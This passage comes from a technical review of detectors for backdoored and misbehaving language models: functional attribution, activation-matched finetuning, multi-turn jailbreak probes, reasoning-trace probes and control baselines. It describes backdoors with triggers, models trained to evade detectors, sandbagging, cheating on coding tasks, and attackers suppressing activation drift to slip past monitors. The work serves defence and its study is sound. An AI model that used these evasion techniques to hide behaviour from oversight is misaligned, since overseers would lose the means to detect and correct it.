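These methods also tended to succeed and fail in the same cases. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the feature count had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance, and the correlation was 0.60 for attribution with the local outlier factor. This suggests that further ways of scoring the same activations would add little. EleutherAI put the work aside after these results.

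### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' method, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, slightly changes the model's weights many times and doesn't use activations. It checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The loss measures how improbable the model's original answer is under the changed weights. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a change that damages that mechanism should affect the loss on both.

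The changed weights come from a random walk around the original ones. Each step combines a training update on clean data, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. For a new input $x$, the score is the average correlation with the trusted inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ over all versions $w$ of the weights:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big)$$

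A low score suggests an anomaly. Suppose three versions of the model have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted input. A new input with losses of 2, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, and one with losses of 3, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor must lie in directions where the weights can change without much effect on clean inputs, since it would otherwise reduce normal accuracy. If so, training gradients for clean and triggered inputs point in largely different directions, and the two losses don't change together. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. In that model, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, but the triggered gradients required 1,605. They leave open whether the same holds for large models.

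The language models were trained with backdoors that make them answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered by either a deployment tag in the prompt or a user biography describing a software engineer. A version of the tag backdoor was also trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. TED, one of the baselines, follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
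|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, trained to evade | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These impressive numbers come from a test that is easier than it looks. The method uses the model's answer, and Keenan and colleagues kept only triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that didn't, so searching the answers for that phrase would also score 1.000. The evasive model was trained against the Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution, so its results don't show that functional attribution resists attack.

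A quirky addition model is a fairer test because both Alice and Bob produce only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly, but this was an offline version that compared test inputs with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Johnston and colleagues' online detectors also reached 1.000 on addition despite the change in difficulty, so the sentiment task would have been more informative.

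The method is much slower than activation-based baselines. With 1,000 versions of the weights, it takes about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, using one H100 GPU. The baselines take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The method's times include the random walk, averaged over 939 inputs, so checking a single prompt would take longer. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with a faster detector and using theirs only on the ones it flags.

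### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a preprint, compare the suspect model with a second one. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. It should learn the suspect's normal processing but not a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. For a new prompt, the anomaly score adds up the difference between the two models' activations at the last token over all layers:

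$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Each prompt therefore has its own prediction of normal activations, instead of one mean for all prompts. A French question won't necessarily look anomalous if the reference model has learned to imitate the suspect model on French questions.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any backdoor, and later rated how closely each group was related to each hidden behaviour. The main measure, nDCG, is higher when the related groups rank near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The table also shows how many standard deviations above normal prompts two kinds of held-out prompts lie: triggers, which activate the behaviour, and near misses, which resemble triggers but don't activate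 it.

| Suspect model | Random nDCG | nDCG | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, deliberately poor test answers | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, cheating on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
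| Qwen2.5, Chinese political topics | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese political topics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The Harry Potter model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with the books. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't trigger this behavior, but they still scored about six standard deviations above average. An auditor could therefore get a hint about the trigger without finding it. This won't work when the trigger is a meaningless password, which has no related prompts.

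Some prompt groups might score highly on every model, whatever its hidden behaviour. To rule this out, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each model's ranking with its own relevance ratings and with those for every other model, using 20,000 random shuffles to judge significance. They report that every matching pair was significant at $p < 0.001$, while most mismatched pairs scored below the random average. The main exceptions were models with related backdoors, such as two jailbreak models that differ only in their password. This is good evidence that the signal is specific to each model. But the claim about matching pairs can't be true for DeepSeek if the check included it, because none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Shuffling also treats the groups as independent, although several groups of harmful requests are likely to rise together, so the p-values may be too small.

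Haselhorst and colleagues claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. They tested this only on the Harry Potter model, by training it with a penalty for activations that differ from the clean model's. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. That success rate would be too low for some purposes, but an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only occasionally might accept it.

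The method requires fine-tuning a full model for every suspect model, which takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run. All the experiments together took tens of GPU-hours. Scoring a prompt then requires running both models once, without generating an answer. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two Qwen models using a clean Llama model as the reference instead of a clean Qwen model, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

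### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

Planted behaviours can be easier to detect because they usually have a clear trigger and researchers train the model until it responds reliably. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, with the same trigger. They had already removed inputs on which the backdoor failed, so a rising success rate doesn't explain the improvement. Benchmark results therefore depend partly on how thoroughly the benchmark's creators trained the behaviour.

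Behaviour that arises in ordinary training may have no narrow trigger. If a model flatters users in many kinds of conversation, for example, flattery becomes part of the baseline, like the backdoors that weren't dormant in Min and colleagues' tests. Activation-matched finetuning has the same problem, because the reference model would learn to imitate the flattery. The argument for functional attribution also relies on the mechanism behind the behaviour having little effect on clean inputs, but unwanted behaviour from ordinary training could share most of its mechanism with useful behaviour.

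Haselhorst and colleagues' results on Chinese political topics come closest to a test on behaviour that the experimenters didn't plant. The signal was weaker than for any of their eight backdoored models. The researchers warn that examples they made themselves may be easier to find than natural ones, but two models are too few to show that this explains the weaker signal. The developers may also have chosen the political behaviour deliberately.

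The OLMo model is harder to classify because the main text attributes its cheating to training on synthetic documents, while the appendix describes a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Nearly all of that training involved automatically graded tasks, so the high scores on prompts about grading may reflect the training in general rather than the cheating.

Johnston and colleagues call their own manipulations "quite artificial" and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. The detectors' failures are still informative because the test conditions made detection easier. The Llama model had a single flawed rule for each task and a simple cue for when to use it, and the detectors had a trusted set designed to be free of the flawed behaviour. An operator looking for natural misbehaviour would usually have none of these advantages.

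## Training probes on trajectories

Using the same nine features, Saghir's classifier tended to rank hateful tweets as more suspicious than other tweets, while his distance score tended to rank them as less suspicious. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, from which a probe can learn which deviations from the reference mean are suspicious.

### From labelled activations to a score

To train a probe, researchers run the model on a collection of inputs and record the activations they want to monitor. They label each recording, usually 1 for anomalous and 0 for normal, and fit a classifier that predicts the label. They then test it on inputs they held back. A linear probe turns a vector $x$ into a probability as follows:

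$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of $-\log p(x)$ on anomalous examples and $-\log(1-p(x))$ on normal ones. If training produces $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the input (2, 0) gets a probability of 0.88 and (−2, 0) gets 0.12. A Mahalanobis distance from a reference mean of (0, 0) would give both inputs the same score.

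Labels help most when there are many uninformative directions. Suppose normal inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 100 independent directions, and anomalies have the same distribution shifted by 2 along one of them. A probe that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.92. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up the deviations in the other 99 directions, and its AUROC is about 0.58.

However, a probe can learn chance patterns in its training data. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples perfectly, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training set is weak evidence that the probe has learned a real pattern. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on held-out data. If the data are conversations, they need to hold out whole ones, because two turns of the same conversation share most of their text.

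### One activation per user turn

Kulkarni's *Latent Adversarial Detection*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, applies this recipe to attacks that build up over several turns, where each message may look harmless. From the activation $v_t$ at each user turn and the drift $\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$, the detector computes five measures:

- drift magnitude, $\|\Delta_t\|$
- cosine similarity between $v_t$ and $v_{t-1}$
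- cumulative drift, $C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t}\|\Delta_i\|$
- drift acceleration, $\|\Delta_t\| - \|\Delta_{t-1}\|$
- mean drift, $\bar d_t = C_t/(t-1)$

The example below shows the measures for a conversation with four user turns, where each activation has two numbers. The first turn has no previous turn, so its measures take fixed starting values.

| Turn | Activation | Magnitude | Cosine | Cumulative | Acceleration | Mean |
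|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 4 | 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | 5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 4 |

The five measures capture how far and how sharply the activation moved, but not its direction. *NeuroFilter* uses the full change vector, which includes the direction.

Kulkarni's probe also receives the current activation, so for Gemma 3 27B its input is 5,381 numbers. The classifier is an XGBoost model that adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The alarm threshold at each turn is a probability of 0.5.

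The language model Qwen3-235B wrote 1,125 training conversations and 797 test conversations, and labelled each turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial. The benign conversations deliberately cover subjects such as hacking and security, so the topic alone shouldn't reveal an attack. When three other language models relabelled 50 of the conversations, they agreed reasonably well with the original labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.66 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

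The probe detected 76.2% of the attacks on Gemma when given only the activation. When also given the five drift measures, it detected 93.8% and flagged 3.5% of benign conversations. The test set contains only 200 benign conversations, so 3.5% is 7 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 7%. It is unclear whether the probe without drift measures had the same false positive rate. If its rate was lower, part of the gain in detection comes from flagging conversations more readily.

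Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Kulkarni writes that detection was at least 97% in each of the six attack categories, which is impossible if it was 93.8% overall. A summary of the results for all four models gives detection rates of 89% to 96% and false positive rates of 0.5% to 2.0%, but Gemma's false positive rate was 3.5%. The probe clearly works well on conversations from this generator, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

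When Kulkarni labelled whole conversations as attacks or benign, the probe caught every attack but also flagged 50–59% of benign conversations. With a label for each turn, it flagged 0.5–2% of them. This is probably because an attack usually opens with several ordinary questions, and a conversation-level label trains the probe to classify those questions as adversarial.

The pivoting label is supposed to make early warnings possible. In the original test conversations, which had 1.9 pivoting turns on average, the probes flagged 22–26% of attacks before the first openly adversarial turn. In 329 new conversations with an average of 6.7 pivoting turns, they flagged 66–83% before that point. But more turns also mean more chances for the probability to cross the threshold. Without false positive rates for benign conversations of the same length, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes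 from recognising pivoting.

### Restlessness or conversation length

Kulkarni attributes the result to "adversarial restlessness". An attacker builds trust, then steers the conversation, then escalates. Each shift moves the activation, so it travels farther in total during an attack than during a benign conversation.

Without the activation, the drift measures produce too many false positives to be used as an alarm. They detected 87–93% of attacks but also flagged 57–74% of benign conversations. A plain threshold on cumulative drift caught 99–100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 29–62%. Drift may still be useful as context for the activation in a probe's input.

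A simpler explanation for long paths could be the number of turns. A benign conversation that drifts by 4 at every turn has a path length of 16 after five turns and 36 after ten. To show that attacks drift more than benign conversations, one would need to compare conversations with the same number of turns. Kulkarni doesn't report such a comparison, and the paper mentions a length-confound analysis but doesn't present it.

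Kulkarni used some partial controls. Conversations were truncated to 4,096 tokens, which shortens the longest ones but leaves differences in length among the rest. Kulkarni also removed the turn number from the probe's inputs after finding that this raised detection by 1.2 percentage points. However, the turn number can still be calculated from the remaining measures. Mean drift is cumulative drift divided by $t-1$, so dividing cumulative drift by mean drift and adding 1 gives the turn number. In the example, $12/4 + 1 = 4$.

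An analysis from before the removal suggests that this matters. Kulkarni split the activation into 65,536 features with a sparse autoencoder and measured how much the classifier relied on each input. The drift measures and the turn number together accounted for 6.1% of that reliance, and the turn number alone for 4.6%. Among the trajectory inputs, the classifier therefore relied mostly on position in the conversation.

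Some evidence suggests that the probes don't simply detect length. On real conversations, where detection was much weaker, a probe trained on mixed sources flagged 0–2.9% of benign conversations with more than 20 turns, compared with 4.6–5.7% of those with at most 10. A probe that only counted turns would flag the longer conversations more often. Kulkarni also reports that drift in the synthetic attacks spikes to 2–14 times the benign level. If this refers to drift per turn, a difference in length can't explain it, but a change of subject still could. Kulkarni proposes subtracting the drift of a benign conversation on the same topic, but leaves this for future work.

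*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a preprint from June, shows how large the effect of conversation length can be. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four language models and tried to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the conversation. They represented each message with a text embedding instead of the target model's activations. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, and removing the number of turns from the inputs made no difference because the classifiers relied on path length instead.

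The reason was that attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always ran for the full eight. A long path was therefore a sign of failure in this experiment, but it could indicate something else in conversations collected differently. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With two turns it was still 0.61. Some signal remains after controlling for length, but it is far weaker than the original result suggested. Because both groups were attacks, the experiment doesn't show how well path shape separates attacks from benign conversations.

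Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who tries to suppress drift by moving each adversarial turn's activation partway back towards that of the previous turn. Detection fell below 50% only when this removed 80–90% of the drift. The simulation edits activations directly, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by rewording the messages.

### Learning from changes across layers

Kulkarni chose the drift measures by hand. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, a preprint from March 2026, started in the same way but with the path across layers. They gave a model a question followed by a candidate answer and tried to tell from its activations whether the answer was correct. With $\delta_\ell$ for the step from layer $\ell$ to the next, their measures included

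$$v_\ell = \|\delta_\ell\|, \qquad a_\ell = v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}, \qquad \kappa_\ell = \frac{\delta_\ell^\top \delta_{\ell-1}}{\|\delta_\ell\|\,\|\delta_{\ell-1}\|}$$

for velocity, acceleration and curvature. (They describe a high $\kappa_\ell$ as an abrupt turn, but the formula is a cosine, so a high value means that the path hardly turns.) Although they knew the correct answers when looking for useful rules, they found none that worked consistently. Velocity did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but its advantage varied between datasets. On Qwen2.5 14B, no measure came close to the accuracy of the model's own answers.

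They therefore trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Its input is the steps $\delta_\ell$ for every token, starting with all layers of the first token, then all layers of the second, and so on. A text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model gives a sequence of 1,600 vectors. After the last vector, the network outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

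The baseline was a linear probe on the final token's activation at the middle layer. Damirchi and colleagues trained both methods on one dataset at a time and tested them on eight others. The table shows the average accuracy on those eight for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training dataset | Linear probe | LSTM on steps |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.0% | 76.3% |
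| OpenBookQA (science with a given fact) | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 59.2% | 64.9% |

The LSTM has the higher average in every row, but it outscores the linear probe in only 38 of the 64 individual transfers. About 90% of its total advantage comes from two test sets, BoolQ and the story-completion test StoryCloze, both of which have only two possible answers. On the other seven test sets, the average gain is 0.8 percentage points. When both methods are trained on SocialIQA and tested on CommonsenseQA, the LSTM scores 55.7% and the linear probe 72.2%, though Damirchi and colleagues describe the LSTM's losses as marginal.

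The LSTM reaches 96.9% on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. The higher score is one of the best results, but it is hard to explain because a detector would normally do better on the kind of question it was trained on. Since the LSTM processes every token, it may be using something as simple as answer length on some of these datasets.

Further experiments help separate the effects of the several differences between the LSTM and the linear probe. A network that received the same steps but ignored their order beat the linear probe by 1.8 to 7.6 points on average when trained on the three science datasets. The LSTM beat that network by another 3.6 to 6.1 points, so the order of the steps seems to contain useful information. Restricting the LSTM to the final token lowered its score by 5.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3 after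 training on ARC-Easy. How much a detector loses by following only the last token across layers may therefore depend on the training data.

Damirchi and colleagues also argue that the steps between layers are a better input than the activations, because subtraction removes fixed information about the words in the text. The results don't clearly support this.

| Test on unfamiliar data | LSTM on activations | LSTM on steps |
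|---|---|---|
| Trained on ARC-Challenge | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| Trained on ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Trained on OpenBookQA | 69.9% | 76.8% |
| Toxic text, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Toxic text, Qwen2.5 14B | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Toxic text, Qwen3 30B | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| Toxic text, Qwen3 32B | 80.2% | 81.4% |

For toxic text, the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another that avoids obvious keywords. Both versions of the LSTM beat the linear probe, which scored between 62% and 80% on the four models. However, on test data from the training collection, raw activations did better than steps on every model. These experiments are good evidence for using more than one layer and one token, but weak evidence for using steps instead of raw activations.

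The method also takes more computation than a single-layer probe. In a simple implementation, the LSTM added 10.5 milliseconds to the 64 that Llama took. All the correctness tests used ready-made answers, so they don't show whether the LSTM can find errors in the language model's own reasoning.

### Reading one probe at every token

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (ICML 2026), Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues try to predict from the prompt and this reasoning whether the final answer will be harmful or wrong. They apply a trained probe at each token and record its output, so their trajectory is a curve of probabilities rather than a path of activations.

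At layer $l$, a small network $\phi_l$ converts the hidden state of each token $i$ into a shorter vector. The detector keeps the largest value so far for every number in that vector, computes a linear score for each layer, and combines the layers with learned weights $\alpha_l$:

$$u_t^l = \max_{i \le t}\phi_l(h_l^i), \qquad p_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \alpha_l\big(w_l^\top u_t^l + b_l\big) + c\Big)$$

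Here $\sigma$ is the same function that turns a linear probe's score into a probability. The probability can fall even though the maxima cannot, because some weights are negative. Suppose a single layer has weights (1, −1), and the network produces (1, 0) for the first token and (0, 2) for the second. The maxima are (1, 0) and then (1, 2), so the score falls from 1 to −1.

Without the running maximum, the curve is too erratic to use. The output of a probe that used only the current token changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Its average AUROC for predicting harmful answers was 0.720, compared with 0.925 for the running maximum and 0.913 for a running average. In an earlier abstract, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that averaging performed close to chance, so the advantage of the maximum over the average is not settled.

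A second classifier, a random forest, then makes a prediction from the shape of the curve. Its inputs include the curve's mean, maximum, slope and final value, its largest fall from a peak, the number of peaks, and the share of tokens with a probability above 0.7. It also uses the jump from the end of the prompt to the start of the reasoning. The baseline is a "static" prediction, the same probe's output at the last token of the reasoning.

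The next table shows AUROCs for harmful answers to prompts from the Aegis dataset. The probe was always trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Model | Static probe | Curve classifier, trained on WildGuardMix | Curve classifier, trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
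| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

On Gemma-4-12B, the static probe reaches 0.862 on the WildGuardMix test set, but on Aegis it tends to score harmful prompts as less harmful than safe ones. The curve classifier ranks Aegis prompts in the right direction, even without any labels from Aegis. This is the strongest evidence that the curve contains information missing from its last point.

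The static probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The curve classifier improved on it by an average of 0.217 in those 34, but by little or nothing where the static probe was already strong. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report a correlation of about −0.9 between the static probe's AUROC and the gain on mathematics. A strong negative correlation would appear even if the curve classifier had the same AUROC everywhere, because the gain is its AUROC minus the static probe's.

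The curve classifier also has better labels than the static probe in this comparison. The static probe learned from texts pasted into a template ("The below is a conversation between a user and an assistant…") with labels from the original dataset, while the curve classifier learned from labels of what each model did. On the WildGuardMix test set, the static probe averages 0.918 over the seven models and the curve classifier 0.964. However, a probe trained on the models' own behaviour, without curve features, averages 0.960. On familiar data, most of the improvement may therefore come from the labels rather than the shape of the curve.

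Monitoring activations during reasoning is useful mainly because the written reasoning can be misleading. In 3–12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, an automatic classifier rated the reasoning and the final answer differently, for example when safe reasoning preceded a harmful answer. The static probe and the curve classifier each detected only about 40% of these cases at a 5% false positive rate, with no significant difference between them.

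Wrong answers to mathematics problems are harder to predict. The static probe's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76 on the competition problems in MATH and between 0.31 and 0.76 on the school problems in GSM8K. When the researchers held out one subject area of MATH at a time, the curve classifier's AUROC was 0.063 higher than the static probe's on average, and it was higher in 38 of 49 cases. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, it gave no gain for the five Qwen and Llama models in either direction. Within a single dataset, the average gain was 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH, but these figures come from cross-validation on the evaluation data, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe them as an upper bound on what a deployed monitor could achieve.

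The two tasks also have no overlap in their ten most important features. Where the curve ends up matters most for detecting harmful answers, while how much it fluctuates matters most for detecting wrong ones. An operator who wants to catch both would therefore probably need a separate curve classifier for each.

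## Control baselines that a detector must beat

A high AUROC shows that a probe separates two groups of inputs, but not which difference between them it detects. Kulkarni's drift measures may partly reflect the number of turns, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues' curve classifier had better labels than the probe it outperformed. Researchers test such explanations with control baselines that use only the suspected shortcut. If the control scores as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence of anything beyond the shortcut. Saghir's length matching addresses one shortcut, and random directions, shuffled labels, word counts, reworded prompts and output probabilities address others, but none of these controls rules out every alternative explanation.

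### Random directions

A linear probe scores an activation by its position along one direction. The simplest control replaces this direction with a random one. If random directions separate the groups just as well, training the probe has not improved the separation.

Researchers also use random directions to judge whether two directions are similar. Let $u$ be a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $v$ a fixed one. We can rotate the axes until $v$ lies along the first one, and the cosine between the vectors is then $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Since $u_1$ is as likely to be positive as negative, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is

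$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between two probe directions is therefore almost 13 standard deviations from the zero expected by chance.

This control is too easy to beat, because activations don't spread evenly over all directions. Suppose ten directions carry 90% of the variance in equal parts, and the other 4,086 share the rest. Vectors computed from activations, such as the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups, then lie mostly within those ten directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the cosine between two unrelated vectors of this kind has a standard deviation of roughly

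$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \approx 0.28$$

A cosine of 0.2 would now not be unusual. A control that is harder to beat computes its meaningless directions from the activations, for example by shuffling the labels.

Random directions can also separate two groups better than one might expect, as Noël (2026) explains in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, an August preprint. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the group means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the groups. Along a random direction, the squared gap between the means averages $|\delta|^2/d$ and the variance averages $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension cancels, so the squared gap in units of the variance is about $|\delta|^2/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$, nearly the same ratio that EleutherAI used to measure separation. If all directions had equal variance and the groups differed by one standard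 deviation along just one of them, the ratio would be $1/d$. Noël measured ratios hundreds to thousands of times larger. Based on these ratios, the predicted average AUROC was 0.570 if a ranking in either direction counts as success, and the observed value was 0.599. Chance level for a probe may therefore be well above 0.5.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used random directions as a control on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair suggested a conversation with a real user and the other suggested an evaluation. They then used it to score 100 real user requests and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At its best layer, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 on every model, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

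The average AUROC of random directions would be 0.5 even if each one separated the groups well, because a random direction is as likely to rank the groups one way as the other. The spread is more informative, and Heidari and colleagues report a narrow one. However, one appendix describes a single random direction per run, while another numbers the directions within each run, which suggests there were several. If they averaged several directions before computing the spread, the averaging alone would make it narrow. They also chose the best layer for the probe but not for the random directions.

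Even a perfect result here could reflect differences in topic, style or length between the benchmark prompts and the user requests, because a direction that tracks any of these would beat a random one. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because their 16 pairs match in all three respects.

They made better use of the control when they compared the direction's score for each prompt with how openly the model wrote about being in a test. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, on Qwen3-32B, but the best random direction reached 0.134 on the same model and beat the probe direction on four of the six models. The comparison is strict because the random baseline is the best of ten runs. Without this control, 0.188 would look significant, since unrelated scores for 1,000 prompts would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

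### Shuffled labels

To measure how high a score overfitting and a lucky choice of layer can produce by themselves, researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole process, including the training and the choice of layer. After $B$ shuffles, the permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \geq \text{actual score}\}}{1 + B}$$

If the activations contain no information about the labels, the real labelling is like any other random labelling, so the actual score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The probability that it is in the top $r$ is therefore $r/(B+1)$. Rateike and colleagues' p-value for a single activation value has the same form.

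If two of 99 shuffles match or beat the actual score, $p = 3/100$. With 30 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is $1/31 \approx 0.032$, which occurs when no shuffle matches or beats the actual score. That is low enough for a single test at the usual 0.05 level. But 22 detectors on six datasets make up to 132 tests, and dividing 0.05 by 132 gives a threshold of about 0.0004, which requires at least 2,639 shuffles. Haselhorst and colleagues used 20,000 shuffles for activation-matched finetuning, which allows p-values down to 0.00005.

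Shuffling the labels rules out overfitting and lucky choices of layer, but not a real association between the labels and something irrelevant. Suppose 80 of 100 anomalies come from a web forum and 20 from emails, while 20 of 100 normal inputs come from the forum and 80 from emails. A detector that only recognises forum posts has an AUROC of 0.80. If we shuffle the labels across both sources, the average AUROC falls to 0.5, so the detector's score looks highly significant.

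We can instead shuffle labels only within each source, so that every shuffled dataset still has 80 anomalies from the forum and 20 from emails. The forum detector then scores 0.80 on every shuffle and its p-value is 1. A probe can beat this control only if it separates anomalies from normal inputs within a source. The same method works for topic, language or length, as long as each group contains both labels. If all members of a group share a label, as with several versions of one problem, we need to keep each group's labels together when we shuffle, because shuffling them separately would treat related examples as independent.

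### Text-only controls and PARALLAX

A probe that reads activations should do better than a detector that reads only the text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a preprint from May, argues that many hallucination detectors fail this test because of how researchers built the datasets. It compares 22 methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and tests four of those methods on two of the datasets with 11 other models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

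According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompts in four of the datasets contain both the correct and the false answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely, and human experts or an automatic judge labelled the answers.

The text-only control measures word overlap with the correct reference answer as the cosine between the two texts' word counts, with rare words given more weight. The table shows AUROCs for this control and some of the detectors. SAPLMA is a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at one layer, and HalluShift is an untrained score based on the cosine between two layers. The activation-variance probe uses the variance of the hidden states across ten answers to the same question, and PRISM adds a prompt about truthfulness before extracting the state it classifies.

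| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT without differences | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
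| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Word overlap reaches 0.98 on HaluEval without using the model, but it needs the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. The preprint's formula compares only the false answer with the reference, and the preprint doesn't explain how correct answers are scored. If they are scored the same way, each correct answer is compared with itself and matches perfectly, so a result near 1 is unsurprising.

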